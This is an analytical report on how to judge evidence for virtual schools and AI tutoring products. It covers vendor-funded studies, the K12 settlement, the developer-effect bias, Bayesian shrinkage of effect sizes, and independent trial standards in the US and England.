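High school students also did worse. UW Bothell's *Ferrare publishes study on for-profit virtual charter high schools* summarises a 2025 study of 11 years of Indiana records. Students at virtual charter high schools were 12.6 percentage points less likely to graduate in four years than comparable students at ordinary schools, and 9.7 points more likely to drop out. The median virtual class had 180 students, compared with 24.5 in ordinary schools. Ferrare and colleagues estimate that class size accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in dropout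 rates. That estimate is less certain than the dropout figures, because schools with very large classes may have had other problems, and classroom characteristics didn't explain the lower test scores in the earlier study of younger students.

Yoo and colleagues followed about 800 Oregon students who moved from an ordinary school to a virtual charter in grade 9. They linked school records to tax records and compared these students with others who had gone to the same schools in grade 8 and had similar scores, attendance and family income. The virtual students were 13.9 percentage points less likely to finish high school and 8.4 points less likely to enter college. Six years after high school, they were 10.2 points less likely to have a formal job, and those who had one earned about 17 percent less.

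The Oregon researchers call these results descriptive rather than causal, because something missing from their records may have led students both to leave ordinary schools and to struggle later. They calculate that, to explain the results, this factor would have to be several times as strongly related to leaving and to struggling as family income is. The students also started high school between 2005 and 2010 and used much older software than today's, although the researchers found no sign that results improved for the later groups.

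There is little new evidence from 2026. Zimmer, Ponisciak and colleagues (2026), in *Indiana Charter School Performance During and After the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that charter students made faster academic progress than similar students after the pandemic. But they left out virtual schools because only two had been open long enough, and those two shared an address and a principal. The study is therefore not evidence that online schools produce those gains.

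### How Pearson found no difference

Pearson's 2018 study of Connections Academy reached a very different result. In its announcement, Connections Academy (2018) reported no statistical difference between its schools and ordinary ones in the percentage of students proficient in mathematics or reading. It also reported that its students were 7.9 percentage points ahead of those at other virtual schools in reading, with no difference in mathematics.

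Pearson argued that earlier studies had ignored how often virtual students change schools. Education Dive's *A new conversation about online schools*, an opinion piece defending the study, puts the rate at 41 percent for Connections Academy and 17 percent for traditional schools. Frequent school changes are associated with lower achievement, so it was reasonable to examine them.

However, the study compared whole grades instead of tracking individual students. It matched a grade at a Connections school, such as grade 4 in mathematics, with the most similar grade at an ordinary school in the same state. The two main criteria were earlier achievement and the rate at which students moved, though states published that rate only for whole districts.

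Suppose that 60 percent of students in a Connections grade were proficient last year and 50 percent are this year. At the schools these students would otherwise have attended, the figure stayed at 60 percent. At a school in a district where families often move in and out, it fell from 60 to 50 percent, as it did at Connections. The change at Connections therefore looks 10 points worse when compared with the schools its students would have attended, but no different when compared with the school in the high-turnover district.

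The second comparison is fairer if moving would have held the online students back wherever they went. But students may also move because their school isn't working for them. In Oregon, about two in three virtual students changed schools the following year, compared with about a quarter of the comparison students, a difference of 41 percentage points. If some of the virtual students left because they weren't learning, comparing their school with others that have high turnover hides part of the harm. Adjusting for each student's own moves would be better than using a district's average. When researchers did that at one large virtual school, its students' losses shrank only slightly.

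The percentage of proficient students is also a crude measure. A student who falls from far above the pass mark to just above it doesn't change the figure. Because so many students come and go, this year's fourth graders may not be the same students as last year's third graders. In *Pearson Studies Seek to Shine Light on Cyber Charter Student Mobility* (Herold, 2018), Ruth Curran Neild, a former director of the US government's education research institute, objects that Pearson couldn't separate good teaching from a change in who was enrolled.

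Pearson paid Gatti Evaluation to do the research, SRI International to review and advise on it, and PwC to audit the data. An audit can confirm that the percentages are right, but not that the schools are comparable. According to Herold, Pearson acknowledged that the study "cannot support causal conclusions" and that matching individual students would have been more rigorous. SRI had approved the wording "no statistical difference", which can mean that a study is too imprecise to find one. Pearson's announcement made a bolder claim in its headline, "Positive Academic Outcomes".

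Pearson later improved the design with a 2021 study, described in its *Evidence highlights*, that matched individual students in two states and followed them for three years. But the study included only students who stayed at the same school throughout, and families are more likely to stay if a school suits their child. The page prominently states that 70 percent of people expect online schools to grow, but the test results appear only in linked reports.

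### The same mistake in a critical study

Critics of virtual schools have made unfair comparisons too. In 2012 NEPC published a report on K12's schools by Gary Miron and Jessica Urschel and called for states to slow or stop the growth of virtual schools. K12 students' proficiency rate in mathematics was 14 to 36 percentage points below the state average, depending on the grade. Only 49 percent of its high school students graduated on time, compared with 79 percent of students in the same states.

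Chingos, in *Questioning the Quality of Virtual Schools*, objected that such figures may reflect the students more than the school. Parents need to know how much their child would learn at a virtual school compared with the school the child would otherwise attend, rather than with the average school in their state. Chingos wanted researchers to compare the academic growth of similar students, and noted in 2013 that nobody had published such a study.

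CREDO's study two years later made the kind of comparison Chingos had asked for, and the online schools still did badly. He was right about the method, but the fairer comparison supported NEPC's doubts about the schools. Work on Ohio's online schools suggests why they look bad in both kinds of comparison. The Fordham Institute reported that their students start each year behind and then lose more ground, so raw scores reflect both the initial gap and the later loss.

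| Study | Who was compared with whom | Result in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| NEPC, 2012 | K12's students with all students in their states | 14 to 36 points fewer proficient |
| CREDO, 2015 | Online students with similar students at ordinary schools | −0.25 SD |
| Pearson, 2018 | Whole grades, matched partly on how often students in the district move | No significant difference in the share proficient |
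| Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2020 | Students who switched with former classmates | About −0.5 SD |
| CREDO, 2023 | Online students with similar students at ordinary schools | About −0.21 SD |

### K12's test gains and the California settlement

K12 had been reporting better results to investors and parents. It said that its students' average gains in 2013–14 on a commercial test from Scantron were well above those of the test's national comparison group, and more than twice as large in some grades.

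The calculation left out students whose scores had changed by less than the test's margin of error. Dropping these students raises the average gain. A small change for one student could be noise, but noise largely cancels out across many students. Suppose that 60 students gain 30 points and 40 gain 5, for an average of 20. If the margin of error is 10 points, K12's method would drop the 40 students and report an average of 30. If the national gain is 15 points, K12 could claim double the normal growth when its students' true growth was a third above normal.

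Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, investigated K12 and the schools it managed. Her office's announcement, *Attorney General Kamala D. Harris Announces $168.5 Million Settlement with K12 Inc* (2016), lists allegations that included inflated attendance and misleading advertisements about students' progress, parents' satisfaction and class sizes. A whistleblower alleged that K12 counted a student who logged on for one minute as present for the day.

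K12 admitted no wrongdoing, and its chief executive, Stuart Udell, told the Los Angeles Times that the company had always followed the law. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on the allegations. A later audit by the California State Controller's Office found no problems with the enrolment and graduation data the schools had reported to the state.

K12 also disputed the $168.5 million figure, as Cavanagh (2016) reported. It agreed to pay $8.5 million and to forgive $160 million in credit that it had built up against the schools under its contracts. The company had a point about the value, since forgiving the credit doesn't seem to have reduced its profits. K12's *Q4 FY2016 Earnings Call Transcript* (2016) reports a net cost of $7.1 million after insurance.

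The corrections K12 had to make are the more useful part of the settlement for judging a vendor's evidence. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Proposed Final Judgment*, which K12 agreed to, barred the company from making false or misleading statements in California about students' progress. It required K12 to publish corrected Scantron results and, from then on, to count students whose results had changed only slightly. It also ended bonuses based on how many students enrolment staff signed up.

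In August 2016 Udell told investors that he "wanted to take the opportunity" to correct an error, although the agreed judgment required the statement. With all students included, average gains were still above the national group's overall, but by less than K12 had reported. Reading gains in grades 3 and 10 were no longer above the national group's. Gains were also no longer more than double the national group's in reading in grades 6, 7 and 9, or in mathematics in grade 9.

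The corrected figures still don't show that K12's schools raised achievement, because they compare students who took both tests with a national norm, as Alpha School's growth claims do.

### Students who switch during a crisis

The best defence of virtual schools is that past scores don't capture everything that affects how students do after they enrol. For example, one of two classmates with identical scores might become seriously ill over the summer and enrol online. If that student then falls behind, the illness may be the cause, but a study that matches students on past scores would attribute the difference to the school.

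Pearson sorted 77,541 Connections students from 2015–16 into seven groups. About 46 percent were in groups that had enrolled because of bullying, health problems or academic struggles, including some who were returning for another year. Another 47 percent mainly wanted flexibility or a different kind of school. According to Herold, more than half of the new students with health problems enrolled after the school year had begun, as did nearly two-thirds of the new students who had been bullied or were struggling academically.

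Hidden crises could explain much of the loss in reading, but probably not all of it in mathematics. If other virtual schools enrol a similar mix, and the remaining students lose nothing, the troubled 46 percent must account for the whole average loss. To produce CREDO's average loss of 0.10 SD in reading, they would have to fall about 0.22 SD behind their twins, which seems possible. For CREDO's loss of 0.25 SD in mathematics, they would have to fall 0.54 SD behind. For Indiana's loss of half a standard deviation, the gap would have to be about 1.1 SD, enough to take a student from the middle of the group to about the 14th percentile in a year.

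Fitzpatrick and colleagues also checked whether disciplinary incidents or a fall in scores before the switch explained the result, and neither did. If a temporary crisis were the main cause, students should recover after a year or two, but the Indiana students didn't. Oklahoma students who had spent three consecutive years at virtual charters were still about 0.4 SD behind in mathematics compared with similar students who had stayed at ordinary schools. Some troubles last for years, so this weakens the defence but doesn't rule it out.

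*Virtual Schools Reconsidered* (Kingsbury, 2026) describes two more problems with the data. Virtual schools don't serve lunch, so poor families have little reason to fill in the free-lunch forms that researchers use to identify them. As a result, a study may match a poor virtual student with a better-off student at another school. Many states also make virtual students take tests in unfamiliar buildings, where they tend to do worse.

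Both problems could exaggerate the losses in test scores. But the Oregon study measured family income from tax records, and an unfamiliar test room can't explain lower rates of graduation and employment. Kingsbury also argues that families may value safety or less anxiety more than test scores. That could be a good reason to enrol a bullied child, but it isn't evidence that the child will learn more mathematics, which is what a vendor advertises when it quotes test gains.

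### Online courses at university

Random assignment would settle the argument about hidden crises. Popular charter schools with buildings sometimes admit students by lottery, which lets researchers compare the winners with the losers. Virtual schools rarely need waiting lists because they have no classrooms to fill, as Yoo and colleagues explain. Universities, however, have randomly assigned students to online versions of individual courses.

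During the pandemic, Kofoed and colleagues assigned 551 students at West Point, the US military academy, to take introductory economics online or in person. Online students' final grades were about 0.2 standard deviations lower, and the gap was largest among the weakest students. The online students later reported finding it harder to concentrate and feeling less connected to their instructors and classmates.

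Removing only some class time seems to harm learning less than removing all of it. Alpert, Couch and Harmon (2016) randomly assigned students to three versions of a microeconomics course. Those who studied entirely online scored 5 to 10 points lower on the final exam than those taught in a classroom, but those who had a mixture of the two did not score significantly lower.

Bowen, Chingos and colleagues (2014) found much the same on six public university campuses. Some students had three or four hours of ordinary statistics classes a week, while others used interactive software from Carnegie Mellon University and met an instructor for one hour a week. Pass rates and exam scores were about the same. Chingos, who had defended virtual schools against a bad comparison, also helped produce some of the best evidence that software can replace part of a course.

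University students are older than most virtual-school students and have already succeeded at school, so these trials can't show how much less a ten-year-old would learn online at home. But students in crisis were equally likely to be assigned to either group, and students taught fully online still did worse in two of the trials.

### How far the comparison with AI tutors goes

The virtual schools' losses do not predict how an AI tutor will affect learning in a classroom, because a virtual school replaces the building, the timetable, the classmates and most of the contact with teachers. A school year of 30 hours a week for 36 weeks is 1,080 hours. A student who uses an AI tutor for half an hour a week spends 18 hours on it, less than 2 percent of that time, and still has a teacher for the rest of the week. Even a poor tutor could hardly lower that student's mathematics score by 0.25 SD.

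Vendors can also argue that language models fix what was wrong with virtual schools, because a student in a class of 180 may wait a long time for an answer and an AI tutor replies at once. That would be a good reason to test AI tutors in virtual schools, but the results so far suggest that getting students to ask questions is at least as hard as answering them.

Online schools have trouble keeping students engaged, and so do AI tutors when nobody supervises the students. In 2015 the research firm Mathematica surveyed principals of online charter schools for a companion to the CREDO study, and the principals named student engagement as their greatest challenge nearly three times as often as any other. Their students typically had less live teaching in a week than students at ordinary schools have in a day. In the reading trial, students working alone with an AI tutor averaged 2 to 5 minutes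 a week. Both products need an adult to keep the child working, and a vendor's price usually excludes that adult's time.

K12 reported that its students' gains beat a national norm on one test, while independent researchers found large losses across online schools, where K12 was the biggest operator. K12's schools may have done better than the average online school, but its published gains couldn't establish that. An AI tutoring company that reports above-norm growth among students who completed two tests is offering the same kind of evidence.

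Pearson could truthfully advertise a study that one firm had reviewed and another had audited, even though the study's design couldn't answer the main question. A buyer who sees "independently reviewed" on an AI tutor's website should therefore find out what the reviewers were asked to approve.

### Unbound Academy

The record of virtual schools is a much closer comparison for a virtual school built around AI, such as Unbound Academy. This Arizona charter school, linked to Alpha School, teaches core subjects online with Alpha's two-hours-a-day model. In January 2025, Pennsylvania's education department rejected its application to open a school there, partly because the AI teaching model was untested.

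Only 10 percent of Unbound's students were proficient in mathematics in its first year, against 34 percent across Arizona, but these are the kind of raw figures that Chingos criticised. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the gap is about 0.87 SD. A loss of 0.25 SD, as in CREDO's first study, would explain less than a third of it, and even a loss of half an SD, as in Indiana, would leave a large part unexplained. Either Unbound did much worse than earlier virtual schools, or many of its students were already well behind when they enrolled, as Meyer allows.

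Researchers could find out by repeating the Indiana study with Unbound's students. They would match each student with former classmates who had similar scores, and still include students who left during the year.

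## How far to discount a vendor's figure

K12 recalculated its students' gains because a court judgment required it. Most buyers have only the vendor's original figure and must decide how much of it to believe. The best evidence on how much vendors overstate their results comes from studies of older programmes.

### The developer effect

Wolf and colleagues took their studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, which accepts only research that meets its design standards. A 2019 draft, covered by The Hechinger Report, included about 170 studies of reading and mathematics programmes, the earliest from 1984. Ninety-six were independent. The other 73 counted as developer studies because the programme's inventor, its distributor or one of their employees had taken part, or because the developer had paid outsiders to do the work. Researchers didn't always disclose who had paid, so Wolf often had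 to ask them.

Developer and independent studies can differ in other ways that affect results. One-to-one tutoring tends to produce larger effects than a whole-class curriculum, younger children tend to gain more than older ones, and small studies report larger effects than big ones. Wolf and colleagues adjusted for such differences. They also compared studies of the same programme and found that developers' effects averaged 1.7 times the independent ones. The draft of their paper gave a ratio nearer 1.8 for the 18 programmes that had both kinds of study, so the figure depends somewhat on the analysis.

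Independent researchers did not find equally large effects when they studied the same programmes as vendors. Vendors' larger figures therefore can't be explained only by companies confident enough to pay for research having better products. According to the paper's abstract, which Best Evidence Encyclopedia reproduces, the programmes developers evaluated "were not simply more effective".

A developer's own study may also find a larger effect because the developer trains teachers better and fixes problems sooner, or because it picks schools that suit the programme. Adjusting for grade, study size and type of programme doesn't rule out either explanation. In both cases, the larger effect could be real for the schools in the study, but a buyer would still need to discount it unless its own school is similar and will get the same support.

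Wolf and colleagues also found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. A government or foundation that funds a study expects a report whatever the result, while a developer can keep a bad report to itself or leave out the worst outcomes. The evidence is necessarily indirect, because withheld studies never reach the archive. But withholding a moderate share of results would be enough to produce the gap. Suppose a programme's true effect is 0.10 SD and the vendor runs many unbiased trials, each with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.10 SD. If the vendor publishes only the better half of its trials, the published effects will average 0.18 SD, or 1.8 times the true effect.

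### Why 1.7 is not a correction

An older and smaller comparison shows why dividing a vendor's figure by 1.7 doesn't work. Ginsburg and Smith (2016), in *Do Randomized Controlled Trials Meet the “Gold Standard”?*, reviewed 27 randomised studies of mathematics curricula in the Clearinghouse and found that 12 had ties to the developer. Four curricula had both studies with developer ties and studies without them.

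| Curriculum | Studies tied to the developer | Independent studies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 0.12 SD | −0.04 SD | 0.16 |
| Scott Foresman–Addison Wesley | 0.01 SD | −0.09 SD | 0.10 |
| Saxon Math | 0.19 SD | 0.14 SD | 0.05 |
| Cognitive Tutor Algebra | 0.38 SD | −0.14 SD | 0.52 |

The developers' figures were higher every time, by an average of 0.21 SD. Excluding Cognitive Tutor, the average gap falls to 0.10 SD. The independent estimates for three of the four curricula are below zero, so dividing the developers' positive figures by 1.7 could not have produced them. Chance could also explain much of any single gap.

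The 1.7 is also an average across careful and careless studies. The discount should be smaller for a vendor-run trial that followed its registered plan, counted every student and used an outside test, and larger for a comparison of heavy users with everyone else, such as the one behind Khan Academy's 0.26 SD.

All of these programmes predate AI tutors. Nobody seems to have estimated the ratio for AI tutors yet, and it could be higher or lower.

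### Combining the figure with earlier trials

Dividing by a fixed number also ignores how precise the study was, and imprecise studies with good results overstate effects the most. This happens even when no vendor is involved. *Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (Sims et al., 2022) examined 22 trials that the Education Endowment Foundation had judged promising. It used the results of other trials to estimate each programme's likely true effect, and concluded that the promising trials had exaggerated it by at least 52 percent on average. Under its harshest assumption, the exaggeration was more than fivefold.

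The cause is the same as in Sierra Leone, where only a large estimate could be statistically significant. This is also one reason programmes disappoint when more schools adopt them, even if those schools run them as well as the first ones did.

A better approach is to combine the study's estimate with what similar programmes have achieved. *The BASIE (BAyeSian Interpretation of Estimates) Framework for Interpreting Findings* (Deke, Finucane and Thal, 2022), a guide for the US Department of Education, explains how to do this and comes with a spreadsheet. It advises reporting the usual estimate alongside the combined, or "shrunken", one, according to CREATE Adult Skills Network's *Researcher Guide on Interpreting Impacts*. The simplest version needs only a calculator. Google's trial in Sierra Leone, for example, estimated an effect of 0.258 SD with a standard error of 0.115.

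1. Choose an expectation for programmes of this kind before looking at the result. Here it is centred on 0.10 SD with a spread of 0.10. That means about two-thirds of such programmes have true effects between 0 and 0.20 SD, and about one in six does harm.
2. Square the spread and the standard error. This gives 0.0100 for the expectation and 0.0132 for the study.
3. Work out how much weight the study deserves: 0.0100 ÷ (0.0100 + 0.0132) = 0.43.
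4. Start at the expectation and move that share of the way to the study's estimate: 0.10 + 0.43 × (0.258 − 0.10) = 0.17 SD.
5. Work out the remaining uncertainty: √(0.0100 × (1 − 0.43)) = 0.075. The 95 percent range is therefore about 0.02 to 0.32 SD.

The choice of 0.10 SD is debatable. In *Experimental education research*, Sims, Anders and colleagues report a median effect of 0.10 SD on broad tests and 0.17 SD on narrow ones, so the starting figure should match the kind of test the vendor used. Giving more weight to more precise trials lowers the average on broad tests to 0.04 SD, and the 141 trials in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* averaged 0.06 SD. Starting from 0.06 SD lowers the estimate for Gemini from 0.17 SD to 0.15 SD.

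| Centre of the expectation | Spread 0.05 | Spread 0.10 | Spread 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 SD | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 SD | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 SD | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Google could argue for the bottom row because the other two West African trials, of Rori and Copilot, had effects averaging 0.30 SD. Someone who expects an effect that large should raise the estimate for Gemini slightly, and schools in the region may well have more to gain. But both trials had serious weaknesses, so this argument would rely on two weak results to support a third. An expectation of 0.15 or 0.20 SD would be easier to defend.

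The spread matters about as much as the centre. It should describe how much true effects vary, excluding the scatter that chance adds to the measured ones. For the other AI tutor trials compared earlier, a rough calculation gives a spread of about 0.09 SD without Maryland's study assistant and up to 0.19 with it. There are too few trials to settle on one value, so a buyer should try several. The choice among them doesn't matter if the purchase makes sense across the whole range.

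The precision of the estimate also makes a big difference. With the middle expectation, 0.258 SD would shrink only to 0.24 if it came from a very large trial with a standard error of 0.03, but to 0.12 if it came from a small pilot with a standard error of 0.30. Dividing by 1.7 gives 0.15 in both cases.

The method can also raise a product's estimated effect. An estimate of 0.02 SD from a trial as imprecise as Google's would become 0.07 SD. MDRC, an American research organisation, describes a reanalysis in which one finding looked more positive, partly because earlier studies had found benefits.

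However, the calculation has to include all of the vendor's trials, not just the best one. If a second trial of the same size had found 0.02 SD, the average of the two would be 0.139 with a standard error of 0.081, and the final estimate would be 0.12 instead of 0.17.

### Allowing for bias as well

This arithmetic corrects for chance but not for bias. If the vendor dropped weak students from the tutored group, the 0.258 includes the resulting rise in marks, and the formula counts that rise as learning. In *A chain as strong as its strongest link?*, Gelman (2023) criticises researchers who trust a result because assignment was random while ignoring how they selected what to analyse and report.

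Project CRISS, an American reading programme, illustrates what the formula can't correct for. Straight Talk on Evidence describes an early trial with 231 students in 12 classrooms, which found an effect of 1.1 SD on a test the researchers had written. If a fifth of the variation in scores lay between classes, the standard error was about 0.28, and the formula cuts the effect to 0.21 SD. A later government-funded trial gave an independent test to 2,338 students in 38 schools and found no significant effect, with slightly lower scores in the programme group. The researchers' use of their own test may explain some of the difference, and so may conditions that are easier to arrange in 12 classrooms than in 38 schools.

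The What Works Clearinghouse averaged the two trials as if they were equally reliable. It reported that CRISS would take a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 70th.

A buyer who suspects bias should subtract it before doing the calculation. The 1.7 ratio gives a rough starting point. If a typical programme's effect is 0.10 SD, developers' studies would report 0.17 on average, an excess of 0.07. Subtracting 0.07 from 0.258 leaves 0.188. The size of the bias is also a guess. If that guess could easily be wrong by 0.07, the study's squared error rises from 0.0132 to 0.0181 and its weight falls to 0.36. The estimated effect is then 0.10 + 0.36 × 0.088, or 0.13 SD.

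That discount may be too harsh on Google, which used an outside firm's test in its trial and published unflattering results. It may also count part of the problem twice, because some of the 1.7 probably comes from publishing lucky trials, which the formula already discounts. Some faults also make a product look worse than it is, such as testing it with teachers who are using it for the first time, as happened in 23 of the 27 mathematics studies that Ginsburg and Smith reviewed.

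### From an estimate to a decision

On these assumptions, a tutor with Google's result has about a 65 percent chance of adding more than 0.10 SD and about a 5 percent chance of doing harm. Those odds apply to schools like the ones in the trial and are less certain for schools elsewhere, such as in Ohio.

The next step is to work out the full cost per student. If a licence costs $15 and each student's share of training, devices and supervision costs another $25, the total for 1,000 students is $40,000 a year, or about $3 per student for each 0.01 SD. The student count should include everyone who gets a licence, whether or not they use it. Vendors sometimes quote the cost per licence next to the effect on heavy users, which makes the product look both cheap and effective.

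Bergman and Chowanajin compare several ways to raise test scores. Messages to parents about their children's schooling usually cost less than $10 a student and raise scores by about 0.05 SD after correcting for unpublished trials, which is under $2 for each 0.01 SD. Large human tutoring programmes average 0.16 SD but cost hundreds of times as much as the messages. Raising school spending by $1,000 a student for four years adds about 0.03 SD. But human tutoring has far more evidence behind it, with hundreds of randomised trials according to the American Institute for Boys and Men, and a school can reserve it for the students who most need help.

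At prices like these, money will seldom rule out an AI tutor, and the lesson time it uses often matters more. Half an hour a week adds up to 18 hours a year for each student. If the tutor adds 0.13 SD compared with no extra lessons, a school should ask what else it could do with those hours. At the rate Eames and colleagues found, ordinary practice on Khan Academy would add about 0.08 SD, so the tutor's advantage over that practice might be 0.05 SD. If the half-hour comes out of reading lessons, the school also needs to know how the change affects students' reading.

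A 65 percent chance of a worthwhile gain is good enough for a purchase the school can undo. With a one-semester licence, a bad choice wastes nine hours of each student's time. A three-year contract could waste 54, and leaving early may be expensive. Some decisions are harder to reverse than the contract suggests, such as dismissing human tutors or dropping a program that teachers have spent years learning to use. These require much stronger evidence than a single trial.

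### Documents to request

A buyer has the most leverage before signing, so that is the time to ask for the evidence.

| Document | Why it matters | If the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A signed list of every trial and pilot, with the number of students and the result | The calculation needs all of them | Assume the missing results are worse than the advertised one |
| The full report, with each group's scores, the standard error and the number of students who left | Without a standard error, nobody can tell how far to shrink the figure | Ignore the figure and plan on the expectation alone |
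| The registration and analysis plan, with every amendment | They show which result was meant to be the main one | There may be no plan, so assume the vendor chose its main result afterwards |
| The part of the evaluator's contract that covers funding and publication | Reports don't always disclose who paid or who could block them | Assume the vendor had a veto |
| The test, or a list of its topics with sample questions | The buyer can compare it with the lessons both groups had | The vendor may want to reuse the questions, so offer to read them under supervision |
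| Minutes of use for all licensed students in several ordinary schools | Students can't learn much from a tutor they don't open | Assume that use is low |
| A list of changes since the trial, and of the support the trial schools received | The buyer may be getting a different product with less help | Ask for the same version and support in the contract |

Usage records can also reveal an implausibly large effect. Ginsburg and Smith describe a study of I CAN Learn, a mathematics program, in which students completed an average of 12 of about 100 lessons yet came out 0.35 SD ahead. Ginsburg and Smith suspected that something else was wrong with the study. In a trial of Accelerated Math, by contrast, 40 percent of the students assigned to the program never received it, which could explain why it seemed to have no effect.

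Some refusals to share evidence are more worrying than others. Student privacy is a good reason to withhold individual records, but not totals for a whole school. A young company may have no registered trial, and admitting this should count for more than a glossy summary. The most worrying refusals concern the list of trials and the full report, because the vendor has both and can easily send them. A vendor may say that its contract with the evaluator forbids sharing the report, but it probably helped to write that contract.

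### When weak evidence is enough

Even without proof that a tutor works, a small purchase for one term is reasonable if the vendor has answered most of these requests, the tutor replaces nothing that already works, and the school can leave without a penalty. It makes most sense where students currently get no extra help. A vendor with no trial results can still qualify, because the expected gain before any trial is small rather than zero, but the price should reflect that.

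The school should decide beforehand what it wants to learn. IDinsight's *Informing specific decisions with rigorous evidence* recommends designing an evaluation around the needs of the decision-maker, which may differ from those of an academic audience. A head teacher with four classes has far too few students to measure a gain of 0.10 SD, so a rise in scores during the term is no reason to buy more licences, and a fall is little reason to stop.

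A school can learn from four classes whether students use the tutor, whether it works on the school's devices and how much of the teacher's time it takes. If students barely logged on, as in the reading trial by Robinson and colleagues, the school would notice within a month. It might write down in September that it will cancel if fewer than half the students reach 20 minutes a week by the sixth week. It should get weekly usage figures for each student from the vendor, and have a teacher watch a few sessions to see whether students are working on mathematics or asking for the answers.

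## What an independent trial would require

Detecting a gain of 0.10 SD usually takes hundreds of classes, so schools have to rely on trials that others run. Most public standards for judging these trials are strict about missing students and tests that favor one group, but surprisingly lenient about who funds the trials.

### What the American standards check

Under the What Works Clearinghouse (2022) handbook, randomised trials that lose few students can get the top rating, while studies that form groups without random assignment usually get the middle rating at best. Studies fail if they have a serious flaw, such as having only one school in either group, which makes it impossible to separate the product's effect from the school's.

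The Clearinghouse limits how far the two groups can differ in the share of students who miss the final test, and the limit tightens as the overall share grows. Reviewers choose between a cautious limit and a lenient one, and use the cautious one if in doubt. The table applies both limits to three trials described earlier, treating the two groups in each trial as equal in size.

| Trial | Missed the final test | Gap between groups | Cautious limit | Lenient limit |
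|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | 8% | 2.6 points | 6.3 points | 10.9 points |
| Rori, Ghana | About 25% | About 10 points | 4.8 points | 9.2 points |
| Copilot, Nigeria | About 43% | 14 points | 2.1 points | 5.3 points |

The Gemini trial passes easily. The other two exceed both limits, so neither could get the top rating, though they might still get the middle one with a suitable adjustment for students' starting scores. When a study has to show that its groups started out alike, a starting gap of more than 0.25 SD disqualifies the result.

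What Works Clearinghouse also rejects tests that unfairly favour one group. In mathematics and literacy, its *Study Review Protocol* (2025) accepts only independent tests for a study's main findings. A test doesn't qualify if the product's developer wrote it, or if the study's authors wrote it and nobody else uses it. This rule doesn't cover science or computing, so the vendor of a science tutor can still base its main result on its own test. Reviewers treat the effect of being assigned to use the product as the main finding, so a vendor can't base that finding only on students who used it heavily. But they prefer the test closest to the end of the programme, so a study doesn't need a delayed test.

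None of these rules restricts who pays for a study or who analyses it. The rating doesn't depend on preregistration either, although the US research institute encourages it under a separate set of principles. A vendor could design, run and analyse an unregistered trial of its own product and still earn the top rating. The Clearinghouse also accepts trials of packages, so a trial of a tutor supplied with tablets and a full-time monitor can pass as long as the effect is attributed to the whole package.

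The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main US federal law on schools, sorts evidence into four tiers, and vendors often advertise their product's tier. The top tier requires a well-run experiment with a statistically significant benefit, at least 350 students and more than one school. The second accepts a good comparison without random assignment, and the third accepts a correlation with statistical controls for selection. The fourth requires only a research-based rationale and a study that is planned or under way, so a vendor can truthfully claim that tier before it has any results.

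Only a significant harmful result counts against a product in the tiers, so a vendor with one successful trial and five that found no effect could claim the top tier. The What Works Clearinghouse would average all six if it reviewed the product as a whole, but it can only review public results. Buyers can at least search its *Reviews of Individual Studies* to see whether it has confirmed a claimed tier.

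The Clearinghouse belongs to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many of the institute's contracts and dismissed most of its staff. The Clearinghouse still updated its protocol that November, to try out a cheaper review process. Two people review most studies instead of three, and they may use AI to search for studies, extract numbers and help apply the standards, under human oversight. How many reviews the Clearinghouse can still complete is unclear. Its protocol has no separate standard for AI tutors, so a trial of one must meet the same rules as a trial of a textbook.

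The cuts came when American schools had very little evidence. As of October 2025, Stanford SCALE had found no high-quality causal study of school students in the United States.

### How England separates the vendor from the evaluator

England's Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) gives vendors less control over the evidence. It commissions and pays for each trial, and normally appoints an evaluator who had no part in developing the programme. Morton and Smith's *Effectiveness Trial of Mathematical Reasoning* describes a typical arrangement. The University of Oxford developed the programme, and the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) evaluated it in 240 schools. NFER staff gave the final test.

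Evaluators also publish their plans and date any changes. The *Mastering Maths evaluation protocol* (2026) lists a first version from September 2024 and a revision from February 2026, with the reasons for the revision. Choudry and Byrne (2019) explain their departures from the original protocol near the top of *Statistical Analysis Plan for Achievement for all*.

The separation isn't always complete. In EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, the Behavioural Insights Team wrote the guidance for teachers and is also evaluating it. In EEF's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, the Hg Foundation helped fund the trial and helped write the guide that teachers were testing. Neither organisation makes the software, but both have some reason to want their guidance to work.

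In 2027 the EEF will run the closest thing yet to an independent check on Google's result in Sierra Leone. It announced that the research company Verian will test Gemini's Guided Learning for six weeks with students aged 13 and 14. One group will use it for mathematics homework, while the other has its usual homework support, and both will then take a test in class. Homework is a harder setting than a supervised lesson, so a weaker result wouldn't contradict Google's, but schools would learn more from it about what happens when they simply turn the feature on. In another of the EEF's trials, the University of Leeds and its partners will test what students remember about three weeks after learning biology with or without AI.

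### The Aila trial

The EEF's trial of Aila, an AI assistant that helps teachers plan lessons, is a good recent model of how to organise an independent study. Aila is made by Oak National Academy, a public body that produces free teaching materials. The EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports results for 464 teachers in 108 schools. The trial is less useful as a model for what a tutoring trial should measure, because it measured teachers' time rather than students' learning.

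NFER's trial of Aila, Oak's AI lesson-planning tool, was open only to schools that weren't already encouraging teachers to use it, according to *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila*. NFER randomly assigned schools to use Aila or avoid it for ten weeks in autumn 2025. Teachers recorded their planning time in weekly diaries, and NFER offered them up to £130 each for doing so. An independent panel judged samples of their lesson materials without knowing who had used Aila, as planned in EEF's *New trial will find out if Oak's AI-powered lesson planning tool*. NFER, not Oak, was in charge of the evaluation's personal data, according to NFER's *School and teacher privacy notice*.

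Teachers in the Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week on planning, compared with three hours and 19 minutes in the other group. This saved them 49 minutes, or 24 percent, and the panel's ratings showed no loss of quality. Teachers in the other group could use any AI tool except Aila, which is the right comparison for a school whose staff already use chatbots. An earlier EEF trial found that ChatGPT saved 31 percent, but its comparison teachers used no AI, so the two figures don't show that ChatGPT is better.

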